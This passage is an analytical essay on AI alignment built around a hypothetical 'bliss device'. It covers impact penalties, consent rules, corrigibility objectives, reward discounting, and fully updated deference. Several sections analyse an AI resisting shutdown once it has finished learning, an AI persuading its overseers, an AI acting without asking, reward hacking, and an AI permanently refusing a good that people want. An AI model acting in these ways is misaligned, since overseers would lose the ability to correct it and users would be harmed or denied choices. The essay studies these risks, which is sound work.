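A bigger difficulty is that both penalties measure the AI's own options. An AI could put a woman into permanent bliss and keep every option it had before. To protect her, designers would have to measure what *she* can still do. Suppose they list 100 things open to her now, such as teaching, raising a child, moving abroad or changing her mind about the device. If permanent bliss leaves her only five of these, her loss is 0.95. If she can switch the device off each evening, her loss is close to zero.

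That seems about right, but the formula assumes she would take the best available route to each state. A user who could press the off switch but craves the bliss too much to do it would count as entirely free. Krakovna and colleagues also suggest weighting some states more than others and learning the weights from human feedback. If that feedback came from bliss users, the weight on children and teaching might fall towards zero, and the penalty would fall too.

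A large enough reward can also outweigh a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues intend this, because an agent that may never do anything irreversible can't break eggs to make an omelette, however much people want one. In the earlier example, the AI's average estimate of the device's value rose from −4 to +6.1 after one satisfied volunteer and to +9.5 after two. A penalty of 8 would hold the AI back only until the second volunteer was satisfied. A penalty of 12 would hold it back permanently, because the device's value is at most +10 under every hypothesis. So a penalty works as a fixed rule only if it exceeds the largest benefit the AI could come to expect.

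The designers still choose the penalty's weight, λ. Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ loosely as how far the designers think the reward might be wrong. If the designers lower it whenever a trial goes well, the safeguard still depends on certainty, but on the designers' certainty rather than the AI's.

### Consent before, between and after

A volunteer for the bliss device knows least about the state when she first signs up, so her signature then is not enough. A stronger rule would have her agree before she enters to a stay that ends on a fixed date, whether or not she asks to leave. She would then stay off the device until its effects had faded, which drug researchers call a washout period, before deciding whether to go back.

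Drug trials often allow about five half-lives for washout, by which time roughly 97% of the drug has left the body. A craving or a changed outlook can last much longer than a chemical, so half-lives would be the wrong measure here. Researchers would do better to ask her the same questions every few weeks until her answers stopped changing, and to see whether she enjoyed her old work and friends again. If she never regained her old concerns, the stay was not reversible, and that would be a reason to stop the trial.

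The first volunteer for an unprecedented experience can't be told what it is like, but may still be able to give informed consent, as the first people to take a new drug do. They can understand how little anyone knows, and they agree to a limited risk, with a small dose, doctors nearby and a right to withdraw. An hour of bliss could be limited in the same way, but a lifetime of it could not. Permanent bliss might still be a reasonable choice for someone with little to lose. Louis Washkansky was dying of heart failure when he agreed to the first human heart transplant in 1967. A patient in untreatable pain might accept permanent bliss on similar grounds, but a healthy teacher would be giving up far more.

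The right to leave may also do little to protect someone who craves the state. The woman with the thalamic electrode could turn her own dial down, but that didn't free her from the craving. If stays end automatically, the user doesn't need willpower to leave, but she still has to decide whether to return. Suppose a user who would be better off quitting has a 30% chance of doing so after each stay. After ten stays, only about 3% of such users would still be going back. But if the chance starts at 30% and halves with each further stay, about half will never quit, however many stays they have. The AI would still have to follow the rule, but the rule would help the user less and less. Longer breaks after each stay might help, as might a limit on the total number of stays.

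Ending a stay on schedule can mean using a person's earlier promise to justify removing her when she pleads to remain. Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements, called Ulysses contracts, in which they ask doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. The Parkinson's patient did something like this when he had himself committed. Philosophers disagree about how much authority the earlier self has. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that a person's earlier wishes should govern her care even if dementia has left her content with a life she would have dreaded. Rebecca Dresser objected that this could sacrifice the interests of the patient who exists now.

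A rule for the bliss device doesn't have to settle that dispute. Society can reasonably enforce a promise to come out, because the later self would have to spend some unwanted weeks outside but would be free to go back. It can also reasonably refuse to recognise a promise to stay in forever, which would take away every later choice.

### Four rules for the device

| Rule | What it stops | What it misses |
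|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters without consenting beforehand | The AI enrolling objectors and citing their later gratitude | People who agree because their friends have joined |
| Every stay ends by itself, and a washout comes before any new decision | Contentment on the device counting as consent to remain | Cravings and changes of outlook that outlast the washout |
| No step may be irreversible | A permanent device, or surgery that nobody can undo | Small losses that build up over many stays |
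| At most 5% of people may be inside at once | A world that nobody maintains, and a shortage of outside judges | Harm to the 5%, and everyone passing through in turn |

None of these rules mentions satisfaction, so favorable reports can't directly lift them. People can still legitimately use the reports to decide whether to enter.

Some of the rules also make up for weaknesses in others. Consent means more when most of a person's friends are still outside, and the cap ensures that they are. But the cap only limits how many people are inside at once. With one-year stays, the whole population could pass through a 5% cap in 20 years, and if each stay slightly changed what people valued, nobody unaffected would be left to judge. A cap on the share of people who have *ever* used the device would prevent this, though it would also exclude most people permanently.

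### Ranking deference above the task

Another approach keeps the AI's obligations separate from its estimate of what is good for people and ranks the obligations higher. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five objectives, in order of priority: to wait for human approval, to keep the off switch usable, to tell the truth, to have a low impact (a version of attainable utility preservation) and to do its task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these objectives, with weights far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the rest.

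Suppose the weights are 160, 120, 90, 80 and 1, and the task's value ranges from −10 to +10. Waiting for approval scores +1 and acting without it scores −1, so acting without approval lowers the total by 2 × 160 = 320 points. By Nayebi's formula, the other objectives could offset at most 280 points (180 from truthfulness, 80 from impact and 20 from the task). Positive reports from a million volunteers can raise only the task's value, which is capped at +10, so the agent still waits.

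An AI that is open to correction waits for a person's decision, and that person may have read the same reports as the AI. Nayebi proves that an agent can be fully open to correction and still do harm. The proof that people benefit assumes a vigilant overseer, who switches the agent off whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutdown. An overseer who used the device herself might not switch the agent off in those cases.

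The guarantee also weakens if the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly. With the weights above, and counting 0.5 as the smallest impact penalty, the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact in a single round is at most

$$0.0875 \times (\text{planning error} + 4 \times \text{error in the learned objectives})$$

If both errors are 0.1, this is about 4%. If both are 1, it is about 44%, although an error of 1 is small when the total score runs into the hundreds. Nayebi extends the proof to many rounds, but its conditions can hold only if the agent values a reward one step ahead at less than a ninth of an immediate one. That is far too short-sighted for an AI whose decisions could shape the rest of someone's life. Nayebi also proves that no general method can determine whether a hacked agent will ever break the rules, although it is feasible to check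 a limited number of steps.

### When human raters keep disagreeing

Some disagreement about permanent bliss may never go away, and an AI could treat that as a reason for caution. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action by

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

where μ is the agent's average estimate of the action's value, σ<sub>m</sub> is the disagreement among its internal estimates and σ<sub>h</sub> is the disagreement among human raters. The other symbols set how much each kind of disagreement counts.

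Singha tested this on a grid with a trap square that gave a high reward but was bad by a criterion the agent never saw. A standard agent entered the trap about 16 times in the final evaluation. Discounting for the agent's uncertainty reduced this to four, discounting for the raters' disagreement reduced it to nine, and using both brought it close to zero. The agent's internal estimates tended to converge as it gained experience, but the raters still disagreed about the trap after 500 rounds of training.

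This looks like a safeguard that more data can't weaken, though the raters were simulated and Singha programmed one of them to score the trap erratically. Real people might well keep disagreeing about bliss, since the dispute is partly about what makes a life good. But if they used the device and came to approve of it, the disagreement would disappear, and so would the discount. To prevent that, the designers would have to keep people on the panel who had never used it.

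Another weakness of dividing by disagreement is that it can't turn a positive score negative. Suppose 70% of raters give the device +10 and 30% give it −10. The average is +4 and the spread is about 9.2. With Singha's settings (λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5) and no internal uncertainty left, the score is about 0.4. The AI would prefer any option that everyone rated +1, but it would still choose the device over ordinary life, which scores zero. If the average were −4, the same disagreement would raise the score to about −0.4, making the device look better. Subtracting the spread instead would turn +4 into −5.2, and the AI would reject the device. Singha chose division because subtraction can make learning unstable.

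### What developers' published rules say

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out principles that the AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. Under these principles, Claude should consider users' long-term wellbeing and not encourage reliance on itself that isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them and not out of compulsion.

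These principles would rule out promoting the bliss device merely because people kept using it. But a contented user would easily pass the test of reflection, so that principle would be much safer if it required her to reflect after a washout period.

The constitution also has a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as those on weapons capable of mass casualties. User wellbeing is not on the list, so Claude has to weigh it against other considerations. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the constitution as a move away from a simple list of rules and towards teaching the model how to think. This approach should help in unforeseen situations, but it also means that good enough reports about the device could change Claude's judgement.

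Written principles also don't guarantee behaviour. In one of Anthropic's harder wellbeing tests, models had to take over conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, responded appropriately 91% of the time, up from 36% for Opus 4.1. In a population of millions, the remaining 9% would still be a lot of people. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* warns that flattery can change a user by repeatedly validating her views. She might then be less likely to object if the AI broke its own principles.

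The company can also rewrite the document. The legal publication Lawfare notes that the document's significance depends partly on future amendments and on who has a say in them. A firm with millions of satisfied bliss users would have commercial reasons to relax its rules.

### Objections to fixed rules

A fixed rule still contains words the AI must interpret. If it learns what "consent" means from human data, and that data comes increasingly from bliss users, it may come to count a contented smile as consent. Designers can replace vague words with measurements, such as a 60-day washout with the device switched off, but the AI may find loopholes in these too. It might run a weaker device during the washout, or call an improved version something else. Each step might also comply with the rules even though the steps together defeat their purpose. A stay that leaves a user with a 99% chance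 of being able to return to her old life may count as reversible, but after 100 such stays the chance is only 37%.

Rules are still useful despite these serious problems. An AI that looks for loopholes is already inclined to promote the device, and without rules it would do so freely. People who are not on the device could keep control of the definitions and judge the combined effect of many steps. This would take time and money, and it depends on the AI not persuading them.

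The other main objection is that a rule can forbid a real good forever. If the device is worth +10 and ordinary life zero, how much people lose depends heavily on the rule. Ten months of bliss followed by a two-month washout each year would still give people an average of about 8.3, as long as coming out was not itself painful. A cap of 5% would reduce the average across the population to 0.5. The case for regular returns to ordinary life is therefore much stronger than the case for a permanent cap. People might accept a cap during the trials and later want to raise it.

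They could decide in advance what evidence would justify raising the cap, such as the judgement of former users who had been off the device for a year, along with records of their health, work and friendships. No amount of satisfaction reported from inside the state would count. This would allow good evidence to change the cap while preventing the trial loop from doing so, though people would still make the final decision, and an AI might try to influence them.

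## Does caution only delay the outcome as AI grows more capable?

People might keep good rules for the bliss device for decades, but the AI would go on learning, and its successors would be more capable. A pessimist could conclude that caution only delays the outcome, because an AI that learns from people will eventually gather enough evidence to stop being cautious.

A well-known argument about off switches supports the view that caution only delays the outcome. An AI that is unsure of its goal has a reason to let people switch it off, because they may know something about the goal that it doesn't. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, which sets out Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument, argues that the AI would do better to stay on, learn everything it can by observing people, and then pursue the goal as it now understands it. By that point people have nothing left to teach it, so it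 has no reason to defer to them. It averages over any doubt it can't resolve and acts as if its goal were fixed. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist the off switch today.

The argument applies to caution as well as to deference. In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, Michael Cohen (posting as michaelcohen, 2023) argues that an uncertain AI is careful because of how much it expects to learn, not how uncertain it is. While the AI expects more evidence about the device, it may hold back. Once it expects none, it acts on its average estimate and may promote the device, even though it is no more certain than before.

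Cohen adds that the amount an agent expects to learn from its own planned behaviour shrinks to zero. An AI with no plans to let anyone near the device might stop expecting to learn about it while still knowing very little. This applies to an AI that maximises expected value, but one that subtracts a large enough penalty for doubt would still hold back.

### Right, wrong or undecided

When the AI has taken in all the evidence it can get, it may have found the device's true value, settled on a false one, or failed to settle on anything.

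People no longer need an AI's caution if it has found the truth. An AI that knows the device is worth −10 will refuse to promote it, and one that knows the device is worth +10 should offer it. Arbital accepts this. If designers could write starting beliefs that reliably led to the truth, they could let the AI improve itself as fast as it liked. They could make it careful in the meantime just by telling it facts, such as that the universe is fragile and that it will do better if it learns for another month before trying anything large.

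The AI might instead become confident of something false because its model of people is wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a game in which an AI has a 10% chance of starting with a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases, the AI does something that leaves people 50 worse off, whatever they tell it. Since they can never gain more than 2, they lose at least 0.6 on average by playing. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI expects a large reward for carrying on. It still updates on people's instructions, but its beliefs don't converge on the truth.

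Hard-wiring the AI to obey the switch raises the average result to +0.9. But if the AI can avoid situations where people could press the switch, the losses return. A fixed rule for the bliss device has much the same strength and weakness.

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of people, so a lot depends on how much harm a small error can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it can do a great deal. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, someone's behaviour can be as close as you like to the AI's model while the AI still gets her reward function badly wrong. But the proof uses an artificial person whose quirks fall on exactly the actions in the data. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove a more hopeful result:

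$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\times(\text{average gap between real and modelled behaviour})$$

Here θ\* stands for the numbers that define the true reward function, θ̃ for the AI's estimate of them, and *c* for a positive constant. If researchers halve the gap, the AI's largest possible average error also halves. In Hong and colleagues' tests with simulated biases and with data from real people, small modelling errors did not lead to large reward errors.

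The condition rules out behaviour that becomes less likely as a reward rises and then more likely again. Ordinary preferences usually satisfy it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Reports about the bliss device might not satisfy it. Users would praise a good device and complain about a fairly bad one, but they might also praise a terrible one that had destroyed their ability to complain. The hopeful theorem wouldn't cover that case, where people need it most.

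The AI might also never settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an AI that can predict everything a person will do, so watching her teaches it nothing more. To infer what she wants, it must also know how her wants lead to her actions, which it can't observe directly. If she never leaves the device, she may love bliss and pursue it sensibly, or she may hate bliss and consistently do the opposite of what she wants, and both explanations fit everything she does.

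Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account, as scientists usually do, doesn't work here. An account that reverses both her wants and her way of acting on them is about as simple as the original. The simplest accounts include absurd ones, such as that she is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does. They conclude that AIs of this kind can't find a reasonable reward function, "no matter how powerful they become", unless designers add assumptions about values or rationality that observation can't supply.

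People constantly make assumptions about when someone is acting irrationally, and they often agree. They agree much less about permanent bliss, so an AI could know everything about how people behave and still have some doubt about the device.

### How much does full updating matter?

Ivan Vendrov replied to Yudkowsky that fully updated deference is not a strong argument against building AI around uncertainty. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented that the learning procedure must still be right in the limit. These remarks are compatible, because an AI that stops deferring once it has finished learning does little harm if the procedure has led it to the truth. If the procedure has led it to an error, the main problem is that error.

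Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doesn't find the argument compelling either, but raises two other doubts about the approach in the comments on michaelcohen's post. To Shah, it seems hard to write a list of candidate goals that is guaranteed to include the true one. It also seems hard to interpret observations correctly, because the designers choose arbitrarily how likely each observation is under each goal, rather than learning it from the world. If these problems disappeared, Shah would accept an AI that maximised expected value and wouldn't let people shut it down. Shah calls such an AI "aligned but not corrigible", meaning it would have the right goal but wouldn't be open to correction.

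For the bliss device, Shah's second doubt seems more serious than Yudkowsky's argument. If the designers misjudge how often people would praise a device that had harmed them, the AI can go wrong after a single volunteer, long before it is fully updated. Cohen agrees that designers would have to get this right but isn't convinced doing so is prohibitively hard.

Russell and Yudkowsky debated full updating in Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell said that an AI with a weak prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. It could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero. He added that even then, the AI might settle on a goal close enough to the truth to give people 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

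Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He thought that by then, any learning rule that anyone can currently state would have led the AI so far from human values that acting on what it had learned would destroy everything people care about. He also agreed with Russell that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than a full description of them, but said this does not help make the AI accept correction. Alexander thought the disagreement came down to whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct.

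Permanent bliss is a hard case for Russell's reassurance. The 99.9% measures how much benefit people get, and a small mistake about values can reduce that benefit by far more than 0.1%. An AI might be right about nearly everything people value and wrong only in thinking that satisfaction is enough for a good life. That mistake would rarely matter in ordinary situations, but with the device people could lose almost everything else they value. Yudkowsky's claim about every known rule is sweeping, and nothing in the exchange proves it.

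### What a more capable AI could do

The trial loop needs volunteers because the AI doesn't know what they would say. An AI that understood the brain well enough could predict their answers without a trial, so limiting the number of volunteers would do little to slow it. Arbital argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI would already behave as if it had made any update it could foresee. This argument about future systems is based on how an ideal reasoner would think, not on observations of existing systems.

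Better prediction could also protect people. By studying the brain, the AI might learn before any trial that everyone on the device will report satisfaction whether or not the device is good for them. It would then know to ignore their reports.

A more capable AI could also design states that get good reports without being good. Gao and colleagues found a version of this effect in language models. When they optimised answers harder against a learned measure of quality, the true quality eventually fell. Applying this result to bliss is an argument by analogy, and a more capable AI might improve its measure as quickly as its designs.

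The AI could also assess many more states, which would raise its chance of wrongly approving at least one. If it assesses 20 new states a year and has a 0.1% chance of wrongly approving each one, it has about a 2% chance of a mistake each year. If it assesses 2,000 a year with the same accuracy, the chance rises to about 86%. To keep the yearly chance at 2%, it would have to cut its error rate per state by a factor of 100.

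Greater confidence would also make people's answers less useful to the AI. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of Rob, an AI that could book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answers always reflect what she wants. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, Rob does better by booking without asking. If Rob were more optimistic and put the value between −5 and 95, that threshold would fall to about 0.3%.

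An AI needs to be suspicious of what people say about the bliss device to resist misleading praise. But if it is already fairly sure that bliss is good and thinks people are poor judges of their own preferences, that suspicion gives it a reason not to ask them at all.

In the most hopeful case, the AI learns to distinguish a good state from one that merely produces good reports. It might do this by recognising wanting without liking in the brain, or by forecasting what a user would say after a long break and careful reflection. In an earlier example, satisfied reports could raise the AI's confidence in the device to at most 75%, because there was a 25% chance that the device distorted its users' judgement. Suppose the AI develops a brain test that flags 90% of devices that distort judgement and only 5% of good ones. The AI's confidence in the bliss device then rises to about 97% if the test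 doesn't flag it, and falls to about 14% if it does.

Such a test would end the deadlock by providing a new kind of evidence. The theorem that better models of people lead to smaller errors gives some support to this hope when its condition holds. But researchers could only measure the test's accuracy on cases where they already knew whether a state had distorted people's judgement. They might use drugs that people praised at the time and regretted later, but they would have to assume that the regret was more accurate than the praise.

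Spizzirri (2026) is less optimistic, arguing in *The Specification Trap* that the gap between an AI's fixed account of human values and the values themselves grows as the AI becomes more capable. One reason is that a capable AI changes the world in which people described their values. Suppose designers train an assistant to get consent before it takes any important action. People come to trust it, partly because trusting users are easier to help, and they start agreeing to things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets explicit approval every time, but that approval no longer reflects people's values as it once did.

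Spizzirri argues mainly from philosophy, but also cites experiments in which AI models with tools and more freedom misbehaved far more often than in supervised tests. Those results show that good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use, but not that the gap between the two keeps growing. The argument also applies only to a fixed account of values, so an AI that kept learning from people might avoid the problem.

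### Adding up the risk

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the AI wrongly licenses a permanent state like the bad version of the bliss device. The chance that it does so at least once in 35 years is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{35}\approx 0.51$$

A small yearly risk therefore becomes slightly worse than a coin toss within most people's working lives. But this assumes that the yearly chance never changes:

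| Yearly chance of a wrong licence | Within 10 years | Within 35 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| Starts at 2% and halves every 10 years | 14% | 24% | 26% |
| Starts at 2% and doubles every 10 years | 25% | 95% | 100% |

If the chance of the outcome halves every ten years, the total chance never goes above 26%, so caution prevents the outcome about three times in four. If the chance stays the same or rises, caution only delays the outcome.

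A mistake can be inevitable even when the yearly chance keeps falling, but it may be too far off to be worth worrying about. If the chance were 2% in the first year, half of 2% in the second, a third of 2% in the third and so on, the AI would eventually make the mistake, but the cumulative chance would take hundreds of trillions of years to reach 50%.

An AI that is approaching the truth should make fewer mistakes each year, but one that is becoming confident of an error may become more likely to act on it. The risks in different years may also not be independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI's model of people has a flaw that leads it to license the bad device in the first year, and that without the flaw it never will. The total risk is then 10% after either one year or a thousand.

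The same arithmetic shows when delay is useful. Suppose people ban all permanent states for ten years. If they learn nothing in that time, the risk resumes at 2% a year, and the cumulative risk reaches 51% after 45 years instead of 35. They benefit from ten more years of ordinary life, but the long-run risk is the same. If they use the ten years to develop a test that cuts the yearly risk to 0.5%, the cumulative risk over the following 35 years falls to 16%.

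Delay is most valuable when people use it to get evidence that reports from satisfied participants can't provide, or to think carefully about what makes a life good. It is much less valuable if researchers only collect more of these reports. It may even be harmful if the AI spends that time persuading people, because it will have partly shaped their later reflections.

Being able to undo mistakes also helps, since the 51% figure is based on every mistake being permanent. If people could notice and undo half of the mistakes, the chance of a lasting one within 35 years would fall to about 30%.

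### Refusing people a bliss they rightly want

The calculation includes only one kind of error. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, considers the desirability of the dopamine drip a difficult philosophical problem. Dai sees two big risks. An AI could resolve its uncertainty about the drip wrongly, or the uncertainty could become a permanent part of its goals. In the second case, people might conclude after centuries of philosophical progress that they do want the drip, and the AI would still refuse to let them have it. Dai worries about this as much as about an AI that forces the drip on people.

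An AI with residual doubt could easily behave like this. If it thinks a bad device would do enough harm, and it doesn't count people's considered judgement as evidence, it will refuse however long or well they have thought about the question, and people in constant pain might lose the most as a result.

People might try to change how the AI learns so that it takes their conclusions into account. Arbital argues that by default the AI would resist this, just as it would resist a change to a fixed goal, because by its current standards the new way of learning would lead to the wrong answer. Permanent doubt could therefore be as hard to correct as a false belief.

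A fixed rule against permanent bliss avoids this problem if people can repeal it. But easy repeal also makes it easier for an AI, or a population of contented users, to get rid of the rule for bad reasons. It seems sensible to make repeal fairly hard, because people can later correct a mistaken refusal but can't undo a permanent state. They can correct the refusal only if they can still overrule the AI. Otherwise, the refusal is permanent too, and there is much less reason to prefer it.
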